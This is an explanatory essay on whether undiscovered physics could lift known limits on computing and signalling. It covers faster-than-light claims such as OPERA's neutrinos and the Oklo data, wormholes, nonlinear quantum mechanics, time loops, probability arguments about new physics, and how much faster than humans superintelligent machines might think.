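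OPERA's team suspected that the neutrinos seemed early because of the shape of CERN's pulses, which lasted about 10 microseconds each. In the autumn, CERN sent pulses 3 nanoseconds long, and 20 neutrinos again arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out the pulses as the cause but not the clock, which was the same in both tests.

The fault was an optical fibre that was not fully plugged in. It carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the underground clock. Less light got through, so the electronics responded late, and the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds behind and recorded every neutrino too early. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had hidden part of the error. The team confirmed the delay with cosmic-ray particles that passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The two detectors' clocks had disagreed by about 73 nanoseconds from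 2008 until the end of 2011.

After correction, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11. ICARUS independently timed seven neutrinos and found that their travel time differed from light's by 0.3 nanoseconds, well within its uncertainty of about 10. In May 2012, CERN sent more short pulses, and four experiments at Gran Sasso all measured speeds consistent with the speed of light.

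A 6σ result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an equipment fault such as a loose cable. The conflict with other data was the better warning in this case, and it was available within weeks.

### Kurzweil's drifting constant

Kurzweil's claim that the speed of light had shifted by 4.5 parts in 10^8 came from a uranium mine at Oklo, in Gabon. What physicists had inferred there was a change in the fine-structure constant, α, which sets the strength of electric and magnetic forces:

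α = e²/(4πε₀ħc) ≈ 1/137

Here e is the electron's charge, ε₀ is the electric constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and c is the speed of light. A fall in α could equally mean that c had risen or that e had fallen. Experiments cannot tell these apart, because α is a pure number, while the values of e, ε₀, ħ and c depend on the choice of units.

The evidence is about two billion years old, and the reasoning goes as follows:

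1. The fissile form of uranium, uranium-235, then made up 3.7% of natural uranium, compared with 0.72% today. With groundwater to slow the neutrons, the ore could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and natural reactors ran there for hundreds of thousands of years.
2. Samarium-149, an isotope present in the ore, absorbs neutrons especially well if their energy is close to 0.0973 electronvolts. The reactors used most of it up. Its ratio to samarium-147 is about 0.02 in the ore and 0.9 elsewhere.
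3. That energy, the resonance, is the small difference between much larger nuclear energies. Electric repulsion between protons contributes about a million electronvolts, so a change in α of one part in 10^7 would shift the resonance by about 0.1 electronvolts, roughly its whole present value.
4. From the samarium that remains, physicists can estimate how well it absorbed neutrons in the reactor, and hence where the resonance lay.

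Damour and Dyson (1996), in *The Oklo bound on the time variation of the fine-structure constant revisited*, concluded that the fine-structure constant, α, had changed by no more than about one part in 10^7. Lamoreaux and Torgerson, in *Neutron Moderation in the Oklo Natural Reactor*, later questioned the neutron energies this assumed. In a reactor full of uranium, many neutrons are absorbed before they slow down completely, which leaves a larger share of fast ones. With this correction, the resonance appeared to have shifted by 0.045 electronvolts, which meant α had fallen by 4.5 parts in 10^8, at more than 6σ.

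Their calculation treated the reactor as infinitely large and uniform. Gould, Sharapov and Lamoreaux (2006), in *Time-variability of alpha from realistic models of Oklo reactors*, replaced it with models of two reactors as flat bodies 70 centimetres thick, mixed with rock and surrounded by wet sandstone. Neutrons leak out of a body that thin, so the earlier mixture could not have kept a chain reaction going. One reactor needed 13 hydrogen atoms for each uranium atom, instead of about three, and the extra water slowed more of the neutrons. Fission products in the ore provide an independent measure of the share of fast neutrons, which was 0.15 for that reactor, while the infinite model implied 0.53.

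The realistic model gives a change in α between −2.4 and 1.1 parts in 10^8, where a positive number means α was larger in the past. The samarium data also allow a second range, from 7.2 to 9.3, which other data tentatively exclude. Kurzweil's figure of 4.5 is outside both ranges. Another analysis listed in *The Constancy of the Constants of Nature* (2011) also found no evidence of a change, but its range was wide enough to include 4.5.

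These limits assume that only α varied. According to *Searching for variations in the fine-structure constant and the proton-to-electron mass ratio* (2012), that assumption is wholly unjustified, because a change in the masses of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, would shift the resonance much more. Two changes could also cancel each other. This is a serious objection to the Oklo limits and applies equally to the claimed drift.

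Atomic clocks avoid the problem. At PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, physicists compared two clocks that use different transitions in ytterbium ions. One transition is far more sensitive to α than the other, so a drift in α would slowly change the ratio of the clocks' frequencies. In 2023, they reported a drift of 1.8 ± 2.5 parts in 10^19 a year. Kurzweil's figure, spread evenly over two billion years, would be about 230 parts in 10^19 a year, about 90 times the uncertainty. The clocks cannot exclude a change that happened long ago and then stopped, but such a change would give engineers less reason to expect they could reproduce it.

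Even taken at face value, the drift changes the speed of light by only 13 metres a second. To double the speed of light, engineers would need a change 22 million times larger, and nobody has identified a condition that would produce it.

### Timing a burst of gamma rays

Some theories of quantum gravity predict that the speed of light in empty space depends slightly on the light's energy. In the simplest version,

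v = c(1 ± E/E_QG)

where E is the energy of a photon and E_QG is the energy at which the effect becomes large. Theorists expect E_QG to be somewhere near the Planck energy of 1.22 × 10^19 GeV, where a GeV is a billion electronvolts. For any photon that astronomers can detect, the difference is tiny, but it builds up over a long trip.

On 9 October 2022, light from GRB 221009A, the brightest gamma-ray burst ever recorded, reached the Earth after travelling for about two billion years. LHAASO, a mountain observatory in China, detected more than 64,000 photons from it with energies of 200 to 7,000 GeV. *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2024) sorted these photons into ten groups by approximate energy and compared how the number arriving in each group rose and fell over time, since the higher-energy groups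 would peak earlier if more energetic photons travelled faster.

They found no significant shift. E_QG must be at least 1.1 × 10^20 GeV if energetic light is faster, and at least 1.0 × 10^20 GeV if it is slower. These limits are eight or nine times the Planck energy, although the paper's abstract gives more than ten. A photon of 1,000 GeV can have gained at most about two-thirds of a second on lower-energy light over two billion years.

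*Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High Energies Using LHAASO Observations of GRB221009A* (Hua, Bi and colleagues, 2025) included photons up to about 13,000 GeV. For each possible value of the effect, the team subtracted the delays it would cause and checked how sharp the burst became, since the correct value should give the sharpest one. Their limits are somewhat stronger, at 1.4 × 10^20 GeV for faster light and 2.1 × 10^20 GeV for slower light. Neither analysis can exclude the possibility that the source happened to emit energetic photons later by just enough to hide their higher speed. Comparing bursts at different distances would reveal this, because the difference in travel time grows with distance.

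Gravitational waves provide another test. In 2017, after travelling for more than 100 million years, waves from two colliding neutron stars arrived about 1.7 seconds before the gamma rays. Even allowing generously for uncertainty about when each signal started, gravity can travel faster than light by at most 7 parts in 10^16.

| Claim or limit | Gain over the speed of light | Time saved on a 100,000-year message |
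|---|---|---|
| OPERA's neutrinos, before correction | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 2.5 years |
| Oklo drift, read as a change in c | 4.5 × 10^-8 | 1.6 days |
| Gravitational waves | At most 7 × 10^-16 | 2 milliseconds |
| Photons of 1,000 GeV | At most 9 × 10^-18 | 30 microseconds |

The time saved is proportional to the gain in speed, and the gain these measurements still allow is too small to be useful for communication. Photons with much more energy would gain more speed. Nobody knows whether the formula holds at such energies, but if it did, a signal at twice the speed of light would need photons of 18 billion joules each, about the energy in 500 litres of petrol.

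### Wormholes

A wormhole would be a shortcut through space, so it wouldn't conflict with any of these speed measurements. It would also remove the limit that light delay imposes between any two places where someone could put its ends.

General relativity allows wormholes, but gravity would close one before anything got through unless something inside it had negative energy. A simple design with a throat one metre wide would need negative energy equivalent to roughly the mass of Jupiter. Quantum theory permits a little negative energy, such as about four ten-millionths of a joule per litre between two metal plates a micrometre apart. In 1996, Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman showed that quantum theory also limits how much negative energy can gather in one place and for how long. Under their result, a wormhole must either be very small or confine its negative energy to an extremely thin layer.

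Tipler's objection probably rests on a theorem that Geroch published in 1967. Under classical relativity, creating a new tunnel in space also creates a time loop or a singularity, a place where the theory breaks down. Kurzweil's suggestion might avoid this problem. As Tipler and Kurzweil record, he cited work by David Hochberg and Thomas Kephart, who proposed that strong gravity just after the Big Bang produced self-stabilising wormholes that might still exist, though nobody has found one.

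Kurzweil was right that physicists would find wormholes consistent with known theory. In 2018, Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov described one that requires only kinds of matter and force that physicists already understand. But a signal takes longer to go through it than to travel around the outside, so it doesn't provide the shortcut Kurzweil needed.

### Nonlinear quantum theory

Some proposals would make each step of a calculation accomplish far more, without changing the limits on signals or energy. They usually target NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles whose answers are easy to check but apparently very hard to find. An efficient method for solving any one of them could be adapted to solve all the others efficiently.

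In ordinary quantum mechanics, states evolve linearly, meaning that each part of a superposition develops as it would alone and the total is the sum of the parts. That is why a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and read off the right one. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson compares the right answer to a needle in a haystack that linearity prevents from standing out.

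Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 what would happen without linearity. Take a puzzle with 2^100 possible answers, of which either one or none is correct:

1. Put the computer into a superposition of all the possible answers, and check them all in one operation.
2. Combine the results so that a single quantum bit depends on the number of correct answers. With a probability of at least a quarter, this succeeds.
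3. The bit's state for "one correct answer" now differs from its state for "none" by an angle of about 10^-30 radians, far too small for any measurement to detect.
4. Apply a nonlinear operation that doubles the angle. After about 100 doublings, one measurement is enough to tell the two states apart.

A conventional machine that checked 10^18 answers a second would take about 40,000 years.

The proposal contradicts a general law, the linearity of quantum mechanics, which experimenters have tested very precisely. In 1989 Steven Weinberg worked out a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics in which the frequency of an atomic transition depends on how the atom divides its state between two levels. The same year, John Bollinger and colleagues at the American standards laboratory in Boulder looked for this effect in trapped beryllium ions and found no frequency change larger than about 6 microhertz.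 Any nonlinear contribution to the energy of the beryllium nucleus is therefore less than 4 parts in 10^27 of the binding energy per particle. Tests on mercury and neon nuclei soon gave limits within a factor of about ten of this one.

An effect this small would be useless for sending messages, but it might be enough for this algorithm because it compounds. At 6 microhertz, a doubling would take roughly seven hours and 100 doublings about a month, much less than 40,000 years. Excellent measurements alone therefore do not rule this out.

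Errors are the larger obstacle. The operation that magnifies the answer also magnifies every error, so an error of one part in ten million in the starting angle would overwhelm the result after about 23 doublings. The usual methods of quantum error correction assume that quantum mechanics is linear. Abrams and Lloyd claimed that one version of their method did not need extreme precision, but Aaronson was not convinced, because one of its operations might still magnify small errors exponentially.

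Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski found that most nonlinear theories also allow faster-than-light signals. In the 2020s, David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran published a version that avoids this. Its effects depend on how widely a particle's quantum state is spread in space, so the older experiments did not test it. In 2023, they and their colleagues put a trapped ion into a superposition of different motions and found that the theory's main parameter, which is zero in ordinary quantum mechanics, is smaller than 5.4 × 10^-12.

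### Time loops and endless calculations

Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain paths that return to their own past. In 1991, David Deutsch proposed that such a loop would allow only states in which whatever enters the loop matches what comes out, which would prevent contradictions.

A programmer could exploit this rule by having a computer receive a possible answer from the future and check it. If the answer is right, the computer sends it back unchanged. If it is wrong, the computer adds one and sends back the result, which no longer matches what it received. So if the puzzle has a solution, the only consistent outcome is that the computer receives a correct answer without anyone having searched for it.

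Scott Aaronson and John Watrous later proved that, with a time loop, ordinary and quantum computers would be equally powerful. Both could quickly solve exactly the problems that need only a reasonable amount of memory, however long those problems would otherwise take. A commenter on *Can somebody explain this to me?*, a forum discussion of physics and computability, points out that this is still far short of deciding whether any given program stops. Aaronson and two co-authors showed in 2016 that computers with time loops could decide that too, but only if they had unlimited memory.

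Nobody has observed a time loop. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics prevent them, because radiation circulating in a loop would build up and destroy it. A commenter in the forum discussion adds that a warm computer could hardly return to its starting point with every atom exactly as it started. There is less evidence either way about time loops than about nonlinear quantum theory, because no experiment tests the conditions in which loops might form, and none suggests that they do.

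The same discussion also covers another kind of curved spacetime, in which a computer runs forever while an observer elsewhere sees the whole run in a finite time. One objection is that the observer would also receive the heat from an endless calculation, which would destroy the arrangement. A supporter answers that a reversible computer need not give off that heat. But a machine with finite memory either stops or starts repeating itself, so endless time helps only if the machine also has endless memory.

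### Hardness as a guide to physics

Physicists trust the second law of thermodynamics partly because every attempt to violate it has failed, and they use it to judge new theories. Aaronson suggests treating the hardness of NP-complete problems the same way. If a proposed theory would let someone solve them efficiently, that would count against the theory. Nonlinear corrections to quantum mechanics, time loops and unlimited precision would all fail this test.

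His evidence is a series of proposals that almost work. For example, a programmer could leave a computer running on Earth, travel at nearly the speed of light and return when centuries had passed at home but only months on board. Relativity allows this, but each further doubling of the computer's time takes roughly twice as much energy, so for exponentially hard problems the fuel becomes as large an obstacle as the wait was. Quantum computers also looked promising, but the linearity of quantum mechanics is an obstacle.

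Aaronson answers three objections. One is that "efficiently" is vague. He responds with a specific prediction that no physical procedure can reliably decide within 10^80 seconds whether a network of 10^8 points contains 10^7 that are all connected to one another. Another is that a law of physics should forbid things outright instead of making them slow. He replies that the second law of thermodynamics is similar, since gas in a box would eventually gather on one side by chance, after an enormous wait. The hardest objection is that the same reasoning might once have ruled out quantum computers, because factoring also seemed hard. Aaronson thinks NP-complete problems are different in kind. A fast method for solving them could find the shortest description of almost any data, and much of what people call insight may consist of finding such descriptions.

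A fast method for solving NP-complete problems would matter for the singularity because it would raise the returns to computation, which no limit on operations per second controls. Aaronson's principle is a weaker guide than the second law, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard even for ordinary computers, and a mathematician could refute the principle without any new physics. Like Turing's barrier, the principle also doesn't cap intelligence at the human level.

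### Unlimited precision

Yudkowsky's endless decimals resemble older proposals. In 1979, Arnold Schönhage showed that a machine able to do exact arithmetic on real numbers in single steps could solve NP-complete problems quickly by packing an enormous calculation into the digits of one number. For the proposal to work, a finite region would have to be able to hold infinite information, so the Bekenstein bound would have to be false.

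There is no evidence that any physical quantity has infinitely many usable digits. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about 18 digits, or 60 bits, which is less than a single 64-bit number in an ordinary laptop. Because of noise, each further digit takes much more energy to store. Storing 60 bits as one voltage at room temperature, with neighbouring values spaced by the size of the thermal noise, would take about 3 × 10^15 joules, as much energy as a 650-kiloton bomb releases. Storing the same number as 60 separate bits takes almost no energy.

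Machines that perform each step in half the time of the previous one have a similar problem. If the first step takes half a second, after fewer than 150 steps each new step would take less than the Planck time of 5 × 10^-44 seconds, below which most physicists think the ordinary idea of time no longer applies.

Aaronson also tested a claim that soap films solve the hard problem of finding the shortest network that joins a set of points. He dipped glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but with more pegs it often formed a longer one, and repeated dips produced different networks.

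### Free energy and heat removal

A machine that kept giving out more energy than it took in, after accounting for any mass it lost, would violate energy conservation. Physicists once thought they might have found a violation in beta decay, a form of radioactivity. The electrons came out with varying energies, usually less than the nucleus had lost. Niels Bohr considered that energy might be conserved only on average. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carried off the rest. Experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956, so the new physics explained the missing energy without giving up energy conservation.

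Measurements of ordinary matter leave little room for new physics that violates energy conservation. In 2005, Simon Rainville and colleagues compared the mass lost when nuclei absorb a neutron with the energy of the gamma rays they emit. The two agreed to within about 4 parts in 10 million. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if the laws of physics do not change with time, so researchers also test conservation indirectly when they use clocks to look for drifting constants. In general relativity, an expanding universe has no simple conserved total energy, but nobody knows how to build an engine that exploits this.

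Even unlimited free energy would not solve the waste-heat problem. If engineers learned to draw power from empty space, that power would still become heat that the Earth had to radiate away. The Kelvin limit would therefore stay the same, and the Earth might reach it sooner if the new supply replaced solar power.

A failure of the second law would be far more useful. The evidence for it would be a device that runs indefinitely on heat from its surroundings and cools them as it works. A one-watt lamp powered by the heat in a litre of water would cool the water by one degree every 70 minutes. If the water did not cool, the energy would be coming from somewhere else, such as a hidden battery. A device that passed this test would let machines turn their waste heat back into work. Landauer's limit and the Kelvin limit would no longer hold, but the Margolus-Levitin bound and the speed-of-light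 limit would still apply.

Small, brief exceptions to the second law of thermodynamics occur. In 2002, a group in Canberra observed a bead in a laser trap gaining energy from the surrounding water for up to two seconds at a time. Theory predicts how often these events happen, and their probability falls exponentially as the energy increases. The odds against gaining one joule this way at room temperature are a number with about 10^20 digits.

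Engineers might instead hope to dump heat into unknown particles that pass through matter as neutrinos do. If such particles drained much heat from the Sun's core, the Sun's vibrations and neutrino output would differ from what astronomers measure. These measurements limit the loss to a few per cent of the Sun's output, or about 6 millionths of a watt per kilogram, even though the core is at 15 million kelvin. A computer chip has to shed far more heat per kilogram, at a temperature where such particles would probably be much harder to produce.

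### New universes

Kurzweil's remaining proposal for getting past every finite limit was to create or colonise other universes. If this were possible, the energy and matter within reach would not be finite. Some theories of the early universe predict that other universes formed alongside ours, and a collision with one might have left a round mark on the cosmic background radiation. Stephen Feeney and colleagues searched for such marks in 2011 and found no convincing case.

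Physicists have also asked whether someone could make a universe. Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven calculated in 1990 that a small region of extremely dense energy might grow into a new universe by a quantum process. Their calculation used an approximate treatment of quantum gravity that nobody has been able to test. If the calculation is right, the new universe would expand into its own space and leave only a black hole in ours. People here could not use the new universe's energy or receive results from computers inside it.

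## Estimating the chance that unknown physics removes a limit

Experimenters cannot test a theory that nobody has proposed, so people who hope that unknown physics will remove a limit have to argue indirectly, usually from the long record of progress or from past cases in which experts wrongly called something impossible.

### Cannell's argument from the long trend

Jacob Cannell, who later argued that the brain is near its physical limits, took the opposite attitude to limits on technology in 2011. In the forum discussion below his post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, he asked why acceleration should ever stop, since it was the overall pattern of history. He meant history since the Big Bang. New kinds of pattern, such as particles and galaxies, appeared in quick succession at first and then more slowly. On Earth the pace picked up again with life, brains and cities.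 He wrote the rate of change roughly as

rate = 1/(A + t) + 1/(B − t)

where t is the time since the Big Bang, A is zero and B is some future date. The rate goes to infinity as t approaches B. Cannell called this "general evidence against acceleration ever ending", and suggested that future civilisations might continue the trend by creating new universes. He also appealed to simplicity, because a trend that ends needs a more complicated description than one that continues.

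One commenter parodied the argument by asking why S-shaped growth should ever stop, since history to date also fits that pattern. The parody works because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. In the standard equation for S-shaped growth, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling is a million times higher than the present level, the growth rate has fallen by one part in a million, too small a change to detect in any historical record.

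Other replies concerned the record itself. The calendar of cosmic history that Cannell used had separate entries for the births of the Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, but only one for the formation of the Milky Way. Cannell answered that a new kind of pattern counts once, however many copies of it appear. This rule is consistent, but people still have to decide what counts as a new kind, and they know far more about recent human events than about anything else. Entries in a list compiled this way would seem to come faster towards the present even if new kinds of pattern were not appearing any faster.

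The appeal to simplicity also fails. The laws that would end the trend are already part of our description of the world, so we need an extra assumption only if we predict an exception to them.

### The argument as a ratio of likelihoods

Cannell's main critic, a commenter in the same discussion, put his objection in terms of probability. Let N be the hypothesis that unknown physics will let computing grow past the known limits, K the hypothesis that the known limits hold, and T the trend so far. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

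P(N given T) / P(K given T) = [P(T given N) / P(T given K)] × [P(N) / P(K)]

The last factor is the odds before considering the trend. The middle factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the trend should change those odds.

The critic argued that this ratio is about 1. Known physics explains both why chips have improved and why the improvement must end, so T is just as likely under K as under N. If the odds against N were 1,000 to 1 before, they still are. He thought the starting odds of N were low because laws that allow unlimited computing are only a small part of the possible laws of nature.

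This seems right about the likelihood ratio, at least for the trend in chips. Cannell could reply that his trend was much longer and that known physics doesn't predict when life or cities will appear. But N doesn't predict those dates either, because it concerns only what happens beyond the limits.

The critic's argument is weaker on the starting odds, which determine the result. He gave no number for them, and nobody knows how to count possible laws of nature or how much weight to give each one. He also assumed that we can tell from the known explanation when the trend will end. In the same discussion, Cannell expected conventional chips to reach Landauer's limit by about 2030, but in late 2026 they are still roughly six orders of magnitude away from it. That mistake doesn't support N, because the limit still exists even if it is further away than expected.

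Only observations that N and K predict differently can change the odds much. Another decade of improvement in chips that remain far below the limits would barely change them. A chip that erased bits using half the energy of Landauer's limit would shift the odds strongly toward N, because such a chip is extremely unlikely under K, provided that physicists had checked for hidden records of the erased bits and found none.

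Cannell also cited the absence of visible aliens as evidence. If aliens existed and spread through space, people should have seen them, so he inferred that civilisations probably develop inward, towards smaller and faster machines. How much this changes the odds depends on how likely aliens are to exist. Someone who starts with even odds on both aliens and inward development should raise the chance of inward development from 50% to 67%, but only to 50.3% if they give aliens a 1% chance instead. Neither figure supports new physics, since a civilisation could develop inward and stop at the known limits.

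### Deutsch's claim about knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch gave a more general reason for optimism in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He claimed that any physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He argued that if people could never bring about some change, whatever they learned, that permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch thinks every regularity has an explanation, and this one would be explained by a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws of nature would forbid the change.

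Deutsch's argument counts everything that knowledge cannot achieve as forbidden, but it does not establish which things those are. Faster-than-light messages, for example, are forbidden if relativity is right about signals, but may be achievable if it is wrong. Deutsch's claim is true in both cases, so it cannot be evidence about whether such messages are possible.

It does count against a different pessimistic claim, that engineers will never build an efficient reversible computer even though no law forbids one. A critic who makes this claim needs to explain what will stop them. Still, the necessary knowledge may arrive too late to matter for a particular forecast.

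Even if physicists knew all the laws, they might not be able to work out what those laws forbid. Wolfram (2009), in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*, argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to follow every step. To learn whether large wormholes are possible, physicists might have to do calculations for one arrangement of matter after another, and in an infinite universe there might be no finite procedure for answering the question. This argument depends on Wolfram's view that even very simple rules usually produce behaviour as complex as any computer's, which many physicists don't accept. Even on his view, conservation laws are an exception, because they let physicists predict some things without following every step, such as that a perpetual-motion machine won't run.

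### Clarke's maxim and the missing failures

In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible.

One of his examples of such a mistake comes from A. W. Bickerton, a professor who in 1926 dismissed the idea of firing a projectile to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that each gram needs about 15,000 calories of energy to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies less than 1,500, and concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself. Both numbers were about right, but a rocket burns most of its fuel early and leaves it behind, so only a small part of the starting mass has to escape.

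Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had already published the relevant calculation in 1903, as Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts. A rocket's final speed is

v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can give an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres a second. Ignoring air and gravity on the way up, the rocket reaches the escape speed of 11.2 kilometres a second if it starts about 13 times as heavy as it ends. Bickerton had mistaken a design assumption for a law, and correcting him took no new physics.

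Clarke's own best-known forecast also relied on established physics. He proposed relaying radio and telephone signals around the world with three satellites in fixed positions above the equator, about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI uses both cases to show that careful calculation can reveal what future technology will be able to do, and admits choosing them to make that point.

Collections of failed impossibility claims have the same problem, because a claim becomes famous when somebody proves it wrong, while a correct one gives people nothing to write about. In 1775, for example, the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle, which means using a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. Nobody has since succeeded at either. Nobody has counted how many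 impossibility claims scientists have made, so the error rate is unknown. Twenty famous mistakes would mean an error rate of 50 per cent if scientists had made 40 such claims, but only half a per cent if they had made 4,000.

Wolfram illustrates the two kinds of impossibility with examples from mathematics. No general formula can solve equations of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots, but mathematicians later found one that uses more advanced functions. However, they have also proved that no finite procedure can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. When an expert calls a technology impossible, the premises behind the claim are a more useful guide than the expert's age.

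### Splitting the hope into parts

"Physics is incomplete" is a much weaker claim than "new physics will remove this limit". To get from one to the other, four things have to be true:

- undiscovered physics exists;
- it affects the limit in question;
- it loosens the limit instead of tightening it;
- people or machines can use it at energies they can reach.

The chance that all four hold is the product of their probabilities, as long as each probability is estimated assuming that those above it are true. This table uses the limit on how fast signals can travel as an example. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

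| Condition | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered physics exists | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| It affects how fast signals can travel | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| It allows faster signals | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Somebody can use it at reachable energies | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All four | 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 40 |

The optimist's result is about 13,000 times the sceptic's, although they hardly disagree about whether undiscovered physics exists. Almost the whole gap comes from the other three conditions. More evidence that physics is incomplete would therefore barely raise the chance that new physics removes a limit, because everyone already believes physics is incomplete. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 1 in the middle column would raise the result by only 1%.

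Past discoveries give some guidance on the other conditions, but not precise numbers. Many discoveries, such as that of the Higgs boson in 2012, affect no limit on computing. Relativity and quantum mechanics both added limits, so new physics can tighten limits as well as loosen them. The energy condition is hard to meet for ordinary matter because, as Carroll argues, unknown forces that engineers could use are unlikely to act on it.

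Different limits would need different tables. The estimates should be higher for the cosmic limit on total computation, because astronomers already have disputed evidence that dark energy is changing. They should be lower for the second law of thermodynamics, at least for ordinary machines, because so many kinds of experiment support it.

Multiplying probabilities like this can also produce false confidence. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones, so the later probabilities should have been higher. Similarly, a discovery that allowed faster signals would probably make physicists much more hopeful about using it. A forecaster can also make any outcome look unlikely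 by dividing it into enough stages.

The sceptic's estimate of 1 in 530,000 may also be too low because the argument behind it could be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the table leaves out something important, and that faster signals would then have a 1% chance of being possible. That alone contributes 1 in 10,000, about 50 times the sceptic's whole estimate. A forecaster who wants to defend such a small number therefore needs very strong reasons to trust the breakdown.

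### Whether better researchers would find new physics

Yudkowsky's 1997 reply relied on machines that understand physics far better than people do. Such machines could improve the chance that somebody finds and uses new physics, but they could not change whether it exists, affects a limit and loosens it. If machines were certain to find and use any physics that allowed faster signals, the middle estimate would rise from 1 in 3,400 to about 3%.

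Very capable AI systems would not be certain to find physics that removes a limit, because research also needs experiments. Epoch AI makes the point more generally, criticising forecasts that infer technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft from the arrival of very capable AI. Those forecasts treat a shortage of skilled workers as the main obstacle and seldom account for how hard each technology is to develop. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. It knows of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a solar-power system. Binder found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double such a system in weeks.

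The same method applies to a large physics experiment. Suppose a project takes 30 years, with 10 for thinking and design, 15 for construction and 5 for collecting data. If machines think 1,000 times faster and nothing else changes, the project still takes about 20 years. If robots also build ten times faster, it takes about six and a half, most of it spent collecting data. More detectors could shorten that stage in some experiments. But physicists who compare atomic clocks to look for a slow drift need time to pass, and those who want to observe a nearby supernova have to wait for one to occur.

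According to Cannell's post, minds that thought a billion times faster than people would experience this delay as almost a million years, even if they could somehow produce a new generation of hardware in eight hours.

Machines might need fewer experiments than people do because they could choose experiments better and learn more from old data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed, without any new measurements, that general relativity accounted for the difference. Existing archives may contain similar clues. But many theories can fit the same old data, and physicists trusted general relativity much more after new measurements confirmed its other predictions, such as how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

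Even excellent engineers may be unable to do some experiments. The Large Hadron Collider is a ring 27 kilometres around that collides protons at 13,600 GeV. With magnets of the same strength, a collider that reached the Planck energy, where quantum gravity should become important, would have to be about 2,600 light-years around, even if the protons lost no energy on the way. Better technology could shorten the accelerator, but not enough. In 2007, physicists at SLAC, a laboratory in California, used a wave in a plasma to add about 42 GeV to some electrons in 85 centimetres. At that rate, each of two colliding beams would still need an accelerator about 13 light-years long. Machines might find indirect evidence about quantum gravity at much lower energies, but using its effects in a device could still take energies they cannot reach.

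### Machines that need no new physics

Machines that discover new physics for us would have to run on physics people already know, because they would exist before the discovery. The first machines that surpass human researchers therefore can't depend on new physics.

John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, made a similar point when he reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* on his website, Fourmilab, in October 2005. He shared Kurzweil's interest in wormholes, time machines and new universes, but thought they were irrelevant to whether a singularity would happen, because it "requires only well-understood mainstream physics". The speculative ideas matter mainly for what a civilisation could do after a singularity.

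Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the authors of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, support this with a calculation in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*:

1. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron, by their account, fires at most about a hundred times a second. The ratio is at least ten million.
2. Suppose that reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another.
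3. A machine could then still think 10,000 times faster than a person, using hardware that existed in 2025.

At that speed, a machine would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. A hundred spikes a second is a low figure, since some neurons fire several times faster. Cannell's post uses a maximum of about 1,000 spikes a second, which would reduce the advantage to a factor of 1,000 and lengthen the 53 minutes to almost nine hours. The calculation covers only the steps that must happen in sequence. It leaves out how many transistors and how much power the machine would need, and it assumes that somebody has found the right software. Yudkowsky and Soares present it to illustrate what physics allows, not as a design.

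Known physics may allow much faster thinking. In a post, Cannell considered minds that think up to a billion times faster than people, each with a core no bigger than a desktop computer so that signal delays stay short. He expected these speeds to need denser circuits and better connections between them, but no change in the laws of physics.

An argument can respect every known law and still be too optimistic about engineering. Walker criticised Kurzweil's estimate of how much a rock could compute because it assumed that each atom could store 100 bits, when Walker found it hard to imagine storing even one reliably. But cutting that figure to one bit would reduce the rock's memory by only a factor of 100. Walker worried more that the wormholes and faster-than-light signals in Kurzweil's book would lead readers to dismiss the whole singularity as speculation, although the case for it didn't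 depend on them.
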